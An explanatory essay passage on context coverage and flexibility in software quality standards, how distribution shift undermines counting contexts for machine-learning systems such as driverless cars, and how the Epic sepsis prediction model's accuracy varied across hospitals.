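# Context coverage and flexibility in AI systems whose contexts of use cannot be fully specified

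## What it means for an AI system to cover its contexts of use

Context coverage is a software engineering term for the extent to which people can use a product effectively and at acceptable risk, both in the circumstances its makers planned for and in others. The makers of a payroll program can list the circumstances in which it will be used. Payroll clerks run it weekly or monthly on office computers, under tax rules that a government publishes, with a start date for each new rule. A driverless car will be used in too many different circumstances for its makers to list them all. They can plan for roadworks, floods, a mattress in the fast lane and a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but the car will eventually meet something they did not list.

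### The vocabulary of the standards

The terms *context coverage* and *flexibility* come from ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), the quality standard ISO/IEC 25010:2011. Engineers commonly define *context of use* in the wording of an older usability standard, ISO 9241-11. imbus' *context of use*, an entry in a software-testing company's glossary, defines it as "users, tasks, equipment (hardware, software and materials)", together with "the physical and social environments in which a software product is used". Under ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2014), a full written description also covers each user group's distinguishing characteristics and goals.

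The 2011 standard defines *context coverage* as the degree to which people can use a product "with effectiveness, efficiency, freedom from risk and satisfaction" in "both specified contexts of use and … contexts beyond those initially explicitly identified". It divides this into *context completeness*, the degree to which they can do so in "all the specified contexts of use", and *flexibility*, the degree to which they can do so in "contexts beyond those initially specified in the requirements". Its example of context completeness is software that remains usable on a small screen, over a slow network, by a non-expert, or without a connection.

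According to a note to that last definition, a product not designed for flexibility may be unsafe in unintended contexts. Under another note, an evaluator can measure flexibility either by how well the product already serves new kinds of users, goals and surroundings, or by how easily someone can modify it to serve them. The two measures are nearly equivalent for office software, but they differ for a car travelling at sixty miles an hour, because nobody can modify it before it reaches the next junction.

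In 2011 ISO/IEC conceded that specifying or measuring quality for every combination of user and task is usually impractical. The two bodies have since withdrawn the 2011 standard and dropped context coverage from its successor on quality in use, *Systems and software engineering* (2023). The new standard treats the context of use as a precondition, which the specifier fixes first and specifies again if it changes. The older pair of terms remains useful because it also covers how the product behaves between the change and the new specification.

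Re-specification also presumes that somebody can write an adequate specification. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), engineers at Bosch, call an environment an *open context* when it has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so that no formal description of it is ever complete, and when it keeps changing after the product's release. They add that the relevant circumstances depend on how engineers build the system. Metal structures by the roadside may matter to a car that uses radar, and heat radiation may not matter until someone fits a thermal sensor. Engineers therefore cannot finish the list of relevant circumstances before they design the car, because each change to the design can alter the list.

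### Why a trained model depends on its context

The programmers of a conventional system break its job into separate functions and write a specification for each. Machine learning replaces many of these with one broad function, such as recognising objects in images, which *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) calls a "large fuzzy function". This makes the standards' formulas for counting contexts harder to apply. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible, so the examples take the place of written rules and a specification.

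Whoever chooses the examples also determines the context, often without meaning to. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, 2021) describes a sensor that detects electric arcs in a switchboard so that a circuit breaker can trip before the arc injures someone. An arc's characteristics depend on the electrical loads attached to the board. If the components age, or if an engineer installs an identical sensor in another switchboard with different loads, nobody can guarantee that the model will still detect faults well enough, even though it hasn't changed since it passed its tests.

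Developers measure a model's accuracy on examples kept out of training, and the result holds for data like those examples. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used donations from university students for comparison. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly from differences in age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. Its accuracy on samples collected that way would have measured how well it separated patients from students rather than how well it detected the disease in older men.

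A trained model also returns an answer to nearly anything it receives. A classifier with two categories, cat and dog, will label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other, because it can only produce a score for each. Engineers who want a warning that an input is unfamiliar have to build one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the methods for doing so. Some use signals from the model itself, while others wrap a second algorithm around it.

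Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operational design domain, the stated conditions for which its makers designed it. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside that domain, as does a sign that the model failed to learn because of how its developers tuned the training. Under the 2011 standard, the Chinese sign raises a question of flexibility, while the other two are failures of completeness. The distinction matters for assigning responsibility and choosing a remedy, but the detector's output doesn't show it, because the car misreads the sign in all three cases.

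### Distribution shift

A distribution here describes how often each kind of case occurs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data the model receives in use. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift, using x for the input, y for the correct answer, and p for probability.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answers to them do not. That is, p(x) changes while p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then works at night. The model should still label a pedestrian in the dark as a pedestrian. They also mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, and simpler causes such as a camera mounting that has worked loose.

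In *label shift*, p(y), the frequency of each answer, changes while p(x | y), what each kind of case looks like, stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common or rarer without its symptoms changing. The effect can be large even when the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. On a ward where half the patients are sick, 90% of alarms are correct. On a ward where 1% are sick, a thousand patients produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct.

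*Concept shift* is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Dive into Deep Learning gives as examples job titles, the diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to repair and can be impossible to detect from inputs alone. If the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings overnight, the photographs would look the same, and detecting the change would require new, correctly labelled examples.

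The standard correction for covariate shift is to retrain the model with each training example weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the distribution of inputs in use and q(x) is the distribution of training inputs. Cases that are common in use but scarce in the training set then count for more. Developers estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish the two sets of inputs. The correction fails wherever q(x) is zero and p(x) is not, because the weight is infinite and there are no training examples to apply it to. Reweighting can therefore help with contexts that the developers sampled too thinly, but not with contexts they never sampled.

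Deploying a model can itself cause a shift. The same textbook imagines a lender whose model predicts repayment partly from footwear, because applicants in Oxford shoes have repaid their loans more often than applicants in trainers. Once the lender bases decisions on this pattern, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without having become more creditworthy.

### Safety cases and their conditions

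A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", according to a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Industries whose products can kill people, such as car manufacturing and healthcare, have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same condition to AI, where the claim is that a system is acceptably safe "for a given context of operation".

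A safety case depends on the context for which it was written. Its tests use particular inputs in particular surroundings, and its hazard analysis considers how the system could hurt someone in a given setting. Its risk estimates combine how bad an outcome would be with how often it is likely to occur, and that frequency depends as much on the environment as on the system. If the system is moved elsewhere, parts of the argument lose their support, although every statement about the original setting may still be true. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of an American workshop series, concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. It calls for the people who write these arguments to state what the arguments do not guarantee and how sensitive they are to a change of surroundings.

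The safety case holds only while the system stays within its stated conditions, so in an open context someone or something has to notice when the system leaves them. Hodge and colleagues therefore want the system to keep checking its safety requirements during operation and to log any violation that would invalidate the case.

### The view that machines cannot read context

Peter Denning and John Arquilla doubt that a machine can do this noticing. They make their case in *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a Communications of the ACM column whose latest reference dates from February 2022. The column starts from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument against the rule-based expert systems of early AI. Human experts may be able to recite their rules, but they cannot say how they tell which rule is relevant at a given moment. That sense of relevance rests on a background of things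 so obvious that nobody has stated them. A machine has only what someone has encoded in it, so it lacks this background.

Denning and Arquilla argue that the objection also applies to neural networks, which form their own rules from data, because training fixes those rules and retraining is too slow to help in the moment of use. They conclude that a network in a new context will neither adapt nor detect misuse. Their most serious example is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. They say an algorithm marked a family's car as a likely suicide bomber's, and the human operator had doubts but no time to work out why it had done so. They cite only unnamed news reports, so the case illustrates their argument but is weak evidence for it. They recommend leaving the judgement of context to people and testing every machine under the conditions in which it will operate.

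Newer systems have put the claim about fixed rules in doubt. A language model's internal numbers also normally stay fixed in use, but its behaviour depends heavily on the text it is given. A user can change that behaviour immediately, without retraining, by describing a new situation or supplying a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that in-context learning holds up better on unfamiliar cases than specialised training does. The claim that a network cannot detect its own misuse is also too general, since Hodge and colleagues describe a range of detectors. But in one comparison of 20 of these detectors, many could not distinguish a foreign input from a familiar one that the model had got wrong.

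*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that training on very large datasets has generally made models more robust to unfamiliar inputs, but that language models remain vulnerable to many of the distribution shifts they encounter in deployment, including long documents and long conversations. A model may therefore perform badly in a context even if it can take in a description of that context.

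### Three claims about AI and context

A trained model can fail on small differences that nobody thought to specify, and can do so without an error message. This claim is easier to defend than the common belief that AI systems are unusually sensitive to their specified context, which Denning and Arquilla's column states in a strong form. The arc detector and the blood test both suggest that belief, but ordinary software can be just as sensitive, since a payroll program would fail completely under a foreign tax code. The loss is also not always large. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models that make predictions from tables of data, using records on home-equity credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. Every model did worse on the shifted data, but even the group of models with the largest average loss dropped only about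 0.019 on a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A further claim is that there is a trade-off between completeness and flexibility, so that the more closely developers fit a system to the contexts on their list, the worse it will do in other contexts. The evidence is mixed. The survey in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* includes specialised models that beat general language models on familiar cases but lose that advantage on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect from a trade-off. In the tabular evaluation, however, the models that scored highest on familiar data also scored highest on shifted data, even though their scores fell slightly more. If there is a trade-off, it may come from specialisation rather than from accuracy itself.

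The last claim concerns systems that are flexible by default and therefore hard to assure. Language models are the obvious candidates, because people can put them to uses that their developers never listed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers typically train such models on a fixed body of text while the world keeps changing, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes new laws, new software tools and new dialects among the shifts that can follow. However, under the 2011 standard, a product is flexible only if people can use it effectively and with freedom from risk in the unplanned context, and a fluent reply to an unplanned question shows neither. People find out whether a model is flexible in a given setting by using it there and watching, which is presumably why *From Approximation to Emergence* describes robustness in these models as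 "closer to monitoring a dynamical system than to certifying a static classifier".

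## How software standards count contexts, and why machine learning upsets the count

ISO/IEC 25022, the international standard for measuring quality in use, expresses context coverage as fractions. In the wording that Kuwajima and Ishikawa reproduce, context completeness is the number of contexts "with acceptable usability and risk" divided by the number of distinct contexts required. Flexibility is the number of additional contexts in which the product is usable divided by the number of additional contexts in which people might use it.

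Suppose a payroll program has to handle weekly and monthly pay in six countries, which makes twelve contexts, and works acceptably in eleven of them. Its completeness is 11/12, or 92%. If its makers can think of five further uses, such as paying seasonal workers, and the program is usable for two of them, its flexibility is 2/5, or 40%. Choosing these five uses takes judgement, but employment law limits the kinds of pay, so another evaluator would probably choose similar ones.

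An open context has no such limit. An evaluator might think of ten situations that a driverless car's specification leaves out, find that the car can handle four, and report a flexibility of 40%. A colleague who adds ninety more, none of which the car can handle, will report 4% for the same car. Neither is wrong, because there is no correct number of situations in which people might use the car. If that number is infinite, as Poddey and colleagues' definition of an open context implies, any finite number of successes gives a flexibility of zero. Evaluators could count only the likely situations, but they would need to know how likely each one is, and there are no frequency data for situations that haven't been listed.

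### The counts that fail

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who worked at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, examined which formulas in this family of standards still work when a system contains a trained model (*Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, 2019). They checked each of the 366 quantities that feed the formulas against four weaknesses of trained models: no requirements specification, no design specification, little robustness and little transparency. Of the 1,464 combinations, 20 caused a problem. Only two of the 20 concerned quality in use, and they involved the number of required contexts and the number of additional contexts, the denominators of the two fractions above.

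They conclude that machine learning has a low impact on quality in use, since it affects only 2 of that model's 61 quantities. This count understates the impact, because a fraction can't be calculated without a denominator.

They trace both failures to the missing requirements specification. An engineer can count the countries listed in a payroll specification, but counting the contexts in a million street photographs requires first deciding what makes two photographs differ in context. Functions are also hard to count. An emergency braking system has to detect pedestrians, who may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, and an engineer could count this as one function or a dozen.

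The numerators are unreliable too. A slight change in the input can change a trained model's output drastically, so a tester who has watched a model recognise one pedestrian in the rain cannot yet count rain as a context in which the model works. Kuwajima and Ishikawa point out that a function in conventional software behaves consistently enough for testers to treat it as a single unit. For machine learning, they propose splitting the data into contexts, tying each measure to a particular data set, and reporting the uncertainty of the result.

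### Splitting the data into contexts

The proposal to split the data gives evaluators something to count again. They divide a data set into parts, each representing a small function or a context, and test the model on each part separately. For a pedestrian detector, the parts might correspond to types of pedestrian and kinds of weather. Experts in the application have to choose the divisions, because the data alone do not show which differences matter.

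Kuwajima and colleagues illustrate one such division with a small table that gives each combination of weather and time of day its expected share of the data. The first column of figures below is theirs. The accuracies and the shares for a second, darker and wetter place are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Context | Share of driving | Share in a darker, wetter place | Assumed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
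| Fine day | 40% | 10% | 99% |
| Fine night | 30% | 20% | 98% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 30% | 97% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 40% | 80% |

In the first location, the model's average accuracy is 0.40 × 99 + 0.30 × 98 + 0.20 × 97 + 0.10 × 80, or 96.4%. The model would satisfy a buyer who requires 95% overall, but it reaches 95% in only three of the four contexts, because it is wrong on one rainy-night picture in five. In the darker, wetter location, the average falls to 90.6%, although accuracy in each context is the same. Anyone can predict this drop from covariate shift if the developers have kept the four results separate.

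Completeness is 3/4 in both places because it doesn't depend on how often each context occurs. An evaluator can fix this by also reporting the share of driving done in contexts that pass, which is 90% in the first place and 60% in the second.

Completeness also depends on how finely the experts divide the data, which is a harder problem. If they do not divide it, the model has one context, scores 96.4% and is complete. If they divide it by weather alone, the model scores 98.6% in fine weather and 91.3% in rain, so completeness is 1/2. With four contexts it is 3/4. If they then split each of the three contexts in which the model passes into town and country, and it passes in all six halves, completeness rises to 6/7, or 86%. A manufacturer could therefore raise its system's completeness by subdividing the contexts in which the system works and leaving the one in which it fails undivided. Two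 completeness figures are comparable only if the evaluators used the same list of contexts, which is one reason the car industry has worked on common taxonomies of driving conditions.

A single 95% threshold is also a simplification. Kuwajima and colleagues set separate performance requirements for each context, using a table of how often the model may mistake one kind of object for another. In their example, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on fine days, when there are many pedestrians, and 85% of each on rainy nights, when vehicles matter more.

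They also discuss CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of things that can go wrong in computer vision, whose compilers had entered 1,469 risks by hand. Testers can use the catalogue as the denominator when they calculate coverage, and weight each risk by how critical it is. The manufacturer does not write the catalogue, so it cannot shorten the list to suit its product. However, the catalogue contains only risks that somebody has already thought of, so it helps with completeness but not with flexibility.

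### Tying each count to a data set

Developers usually draw their training and test sets from a single pool of data. Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose distinguishing data sets by purpose, so that training data expresses the design, test data expresses the requirements, and operational data records what people actually did with the system. A claim about required contexts would then have to refer to the test data, and a claim about actual use to the operational data.

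To make this possible, Kuwajima and colleagues would reverse the usual order of work. Developers would first specify the environment, as in the weather table, then collect test data to match it, and only then assemble training data that helps the model do well on those tests. The table would remain useful after release. If a car's logs showed that 40% of its driving was on rainy nights, when the specification had assumed 10%, its operator would know that the context had changed and the old average no longer applied. They also mention a monitor that records which parts of a neural network become active during training and raises an alarm when a new input produces an unfamiliar pattern.

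These steps repair completeness fairly well but do less for flexibility, which Kuwajima and Ishikawa also expect splitting to repair. Splitting a data set yields only the contexts already in it, and test data that follow the specification contain no contexts from outside it. Operational data will contain some. An operator could report, for example, that a fleet coped with 40 of the 50 unplanned situations it met last year. That figure has a real denominator, but obtaining it requires exposing people to all 50 situations, and it gives little assurance about situations the fleet has not yet met.

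### Reporting the uncertainty

A trained model may sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same task, so its accuracy in any context is an estimate. Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest that evaluators attach an index of uncertainty, such as bias or variance, to every count of successes. Without one, a completeness of 3/4 looks exact.

The uncertainty depends mainly on how many tests each context receives. If a model gets 97% of 2,500 test pictures right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the model almost certainly clears a 95% bar. If it gets 97% of 78 pictures right, the margin is nearly 4 points, and the true figure could easily be below the bar. The more contexts a specification has, the more often evaluators will have to work with samples this small.

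### Three trade-offs between completeness and flexibility

Whatever effect training has on a model's performance in unlisted contexts, three trade-offs come from the way people write specifications and spend test budgets.

When someone adds a context to the specification, it stops counting towards flexibility and starts counting towards completeness. Take the car that passes in three of its four specified contexts, and suppose for the moment that people might use it in exactly ten others and that it is usable in four of those, including fog. Its completeness is 75% and its flexibility 40%. If the manufacturer adds fog to the specification, completeness rises to 4/5, or 80%, and flexibility falls to 3/9, or 33%. If it instead adds snow, where the car is not usable, completeness falls to 3/5, or 60%, and flexibility rises to 4/9, or 44%. The car itself has not changed in either case, so a manufacturer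 that cares about its completeness score has a reason to specify only contexts the car can already handle. That is honest, but a high score may then be the result of specifying few contexts.

A fixed test budget creates a trade-off with more serious consequences, because adding contexts leaves fewer tests for each. Suppose a manufacturer can afford 10,000 tests and divides them evenly among four contexts, so that each receives 2,500. If it then adds five attributes with two values each (town or country, dry or icy road, light or heavy traffic, roadworks or none, clean or dirty camera), there are 4 × 2⁵ = 128 contexts, and each receives about 78 tests. If it instead distributes the tests by share of driving, the 32 varieties of rainy night receive about 31 each.

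With 78 tests, a model meets the 95% threshold if it makes no more than three errors. A model whose true accuracy in a context is 97% will fail by bad luck about one time in five, and one whose true accuracy is 93% will pass by good luck about as often. If the model's true accuracy were 97% in all 128 contexts, an evaluator should expect it to fail in about 26 of them, and would report a completeness of roughly 79% instead of 100%. The longer list describes the world better, but the result for each context is less reliable. Testing the listed contexts also leaves fewer tests for trying the car in unlisted ones. And 95% accuracy is a modest target, since proving a very low rate of dangerous failures takes far more tests.

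*Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues, 2021) recommends pairwise testing as a partial remedy for systems with too many combinations to try. The tester chooses a small set of combinations in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. For the seven two-valued attributes above, six of the 128 combinations are enough, and each can receive more than 1,600 tests. This method finds faults like the weakness on rainy nights, which appears when rain and darkness occur together, though either alone causes little trouble.

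Pairwise testing relies on research showing that most defects involve only a few interacting parameters. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues concede that it may not be enough for safety-critical systems such as driverless cars, and that research has not settled how rigorous the testing needs to be. A fault that appears only on an icy road, at night, with a dirty camera could be among the 122 combinations the tester skipped.

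The remaining trade-off arises when a manufacturer shortens the list. If it forbids driving on rainy nights, the car passes in all three remaining contexts, with an average accuracy of 98.2%. Customers lose 10% of their driving in the first place and 40% in the second. Rainy nights also become one of the contexts in which people might use the car against instructions or be caught by the weather halfway home, so flexibility falls as completeness rises. Kuwajima and colleagues regard such restrictions as unavoidable, because no machine learning system can operate in every environment. The car industry sets them out in an operational design domain. A restriction works only if the car or its driver can tell when it applies, and it has to leave enough permitted driving for the car to be worth buying.

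### What happened to context coverage in the standards

ISO/IEC (2011) listed context coverage as one of five characteristics of quality in use. In 2023, two ISO/IEC committees treated it in opposite ways.

The committee for artificial intelligence produced ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems. *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Natale, 2022) describes the draft, which kept all five characteristics, including context coverage, and added a heading for transparency and another for the mitigation of societal and ethical risks.

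ISO/IEC 25019, published in November 2023, dropped context coverage, and the foreword to its final proof lists the removal among the main changes (ISO/IEC, 2023). The new model's three characteristics are beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability (arc42, *ISO/IEC 25019*).

ISO and IEC withdrew the 2011 standard on 4 March 2024, but the formulas remained in ISO/IEC 25022. AIST (2025), a Japanese national research institute, noted in slides from September 2025 that ISO/IEC 25022 still measured the old model, and said the next task was to make the new one measurable. *Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use* also concludes that ISO/IEC 25022 needs to be revised because of the 2023 model. An evaluator could therefore still use ISO/IEC 25022 to calculate context completeness after the model that defined it had been withdrawn.

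The AI standard, ISO/IEC 25059, is also under revision. JUSE's *SQuBOKガイド V3 参照規格に関連する新たな規格* (2025), a list of new standards from a Japanese engineering association, recorded the second edition as a committee draft. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a draft international standard on which voting had closed. By early September, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* listed it as a final draft, the last stage before publication, so the 2023 edition would still have been in force. If the committee aligns the second edition with the new quality-in-use model, context coverage will presumably disappear from the AI standard as well.

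The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, which now covers only product quality, keeps the word *flexibility* but uses it for what engineers used to call portability. ISO/IEC (2026) confirm the change of name in a draft on measuring product quality, and they list measures of flexibility that include how easily someone can install the product or use it to replace another. arc42 gives the definition as the degree to which people can adapt a product to different or changing hardware, software or surroundings. This covers how easily people can modify a product, but not how well an unmodified product works in a context nobody planned for. A supplier who advertises "flexibility" under the 2023 standard may mean only that the software runs on several operating systems.

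### How testers now learn the subject

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers, has made a similar change. In its 2021 syllabus on testing AI, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues define flexibility as the ability to use a system in situations outside its original requirements, and adaptability as the ease with which someone can modify it for new situations. The 2011 standard had used one word for both properties. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues consider both useful when developers do not fully know the operating environment at release.

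Their acceptance criteria for flexibility are vague. A tester should "consider how the system copes in contexts outside the initial specification" and check how much time and what resources the system needs to change itself, but gets no guidance on how many contexts to try or what counts as coping. They also want the requirements for flexibility and adaptability to describe any changes of environment to which the system should adapt. But changes written into the requirements become specified contexts, so testing them measures completeness rather than flexibility.

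In April 2026 the board issued a rewritten syllabus, *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026). It concentrates on the characteristics that ISO/IEC 25059 adds or modifies, and no longer lists flexibility. The closest characteristics it does list are functional adaptability and AI robustness. A system has functional adaptability if it can adjust by itself to changes in its surroundings after release. It is robust if its outputs stay as correct as before despite faulty or hostile inputs, outside interference, harsh conditions or misuse.

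The new example criteria are much more precise. An engine management system must adapt within 20 seconds of crossing a specified altitude. A small AI device must switch to a reduced-power mode, rather than crash, after its internal temperature has stayed above 85°C for ten seconds. Testers can repeat these checks and report a pass or a fail, which was hardly possible with the 2021 criteria. But each example names its circumstance in advance, so a system could pass them all and still fail in a situation that nobody had written down. In moving to these criteria, the board also dropped a heading in the 2021 syllabus that covered testing outside the specification.

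### Context as a precondition

Making the context a precondition, as ISO/IEC 25019 does, has the logical advantage that the model no longer lists a property of the whole set of contexts beside properties of individual contexts. The 2011 model listed context coverage, which describes how many contexts people fare well in, beside effectiveness and freedom from risk, which describe how well they fare in a given context. The new model also avoids the only two quantities in the quality-in-use formulas that Kuwajima and colleagues found unmeasurable for machine learning.

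The change also makes it harder to extend a claim to a new context without saying so. Suppose a bus company has evaluated a driverless shuttle in daylight and wants to run it at night. Under the scope in ISO/IEC (2023), someone has to specify the night service as a new context before the quality-in-use model applies to it, so the company cannot cite the daytime result as evidence that the shuttle is flexible.

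The harm occurs after the context changes and before a new specification is written. ISO/IEC expect evaluators to notice such changes through their quality evaluations and to feed them back into "the next quality improvement cycle". That may be soon enough for a payroll program but too late for a driving system, because fog can form during a single journey.

Two driverless cars might perform equally well in every specified context but behave differently in fog, which their specifications do not mention. One slows and pulls over, while the other continues at sixty miles an hour. An evaluator who follows the 2023 quality-in-use model will rate them equally until somebody adds fog to the specification. Under the 2011 model, the evaluator could at least have recorded the difference as one of flexibility, even without a sound fraction to express it.

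The 2023 product-quality standard makes up for part of this loss. It adds safety as a characteristic, and ISO/IEC lists fail-safe behaviour and hazard warning among the headings, so an evaluator could give the first car credit for pulling over. But a car that stopped safely whenever it met something unfamiliar would do well under those headings, even though it left its passengers at the roadside and would not have counted as flexible in the 2011 sense.

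## The Epic sepsis alarm in hospitals it was not developed in

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Epic Systems, whose medical-record software many of those hospitals use, also supplies a model that estimates which patients are about to develop sepsis. The model's context of use is much easier to specify than a driverless car's. The users are doctors and nurses, the patients are adults in hospital, and the data come from Epic's record system. Yet the model's accuracy has varied widely among hospitals that fit this description. Under the 2011 standard, inadequate accuracy at one of these hospitals is a failure of completeness, because the hospital used the model within its specified context.

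### How the alarm works

Epic built the first version of the alarm from the records of three health systems. It is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a patient a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a risk of sepsis. The facts include the patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures, according to *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019).

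The software recalculates the score, which runs from 0 to 100, throughout a patient's stay. It did so every 20 minutes at the University of Michigan's hospital, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, clinicians receive an alert and can examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. Early antibiotics and fluids are associated with lower mortality, so an alert is most useful when it arrives before clinicians suspect sepsis.

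### The validation at Michigan Medicine

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a validation of the model. They compared its scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it combined a diagnosis code for sepsis with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. That gave 2,552 cases, or 7% of stays.

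The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

At a threshold of 6, the model would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It is meant to catch patients with sepsis who have not received antibiotics in time, and it flagged such a patient in 183 stays.

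Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

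The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. The 183 patients are a better argument. A hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one, and it might reasonably accept that if each check took a nurse two minutes. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

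### The revised model in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees each correcting the errors of those before it, and a hospital can train it further on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had done this further training. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

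| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old at every site. On the same patients, the old version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alerts were right. But even at the best site, about three in four of the new version's alerts were false. The table counts only the first alert for each patient. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within twelve hours.

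TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies covered its first-generation models. That is a fair reason not to apply the figure to the new version, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still running the old one, compared with 95 on the new.

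### How often patients have sepsis

Hospitals differ in how common sepsis is, and this label shift changes the share of alerts that are right even if the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of patients who have a condition and stays silent for 90% of those who do not. Then 47% of its alerts are right in a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, compared with 7.5% in a hospital where 1% have it.

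This alarm alerts for 80% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it, so an alert multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by eight. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9 in the first hospital, and odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99 in the second.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The AUC was almost the same in its academic hospitals (0.88), its community hospitals (0.90) and its two critical access hospitals (0.89), which are small and usually rural. But sepsis occurred in 3.9% of encounters at the academic hospitals and only 0.9% at the critical access hospitals. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, averaged 0.25 at the academic hospitals and 0.12 at the critical access hospitals.

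The frequency of sepsis also explains much of an apparent contradiction between two studies of the first version. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, tested it in five Colorado hospitals in 2017 and found that 44% of alerts were right, compared with 12% at Michigan. The false alarm rates were similar, at about 19% of patients without sepsis in Colorado and 17% at Michigan. But sepsis occurred in 18% of the Colorado stays and only 7% of Michigan's. At Michigan's rate, only about one in five Colorado alerts would have been right. The rest of the gap comes from sensitivity, which was 66% in Colorado and 33% at Michigan, although Colorado's threshold was also one point lower.

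### Different patients and different records

At MetroHealth, 20% of the alerts were correct, even though the frequency of sepsis alone would have made them the least reliable in the table. With Michigan's rate of false alarms, about 6% would have been correct. The figure was higher because the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it much better at MetroHealth than at Michigan.

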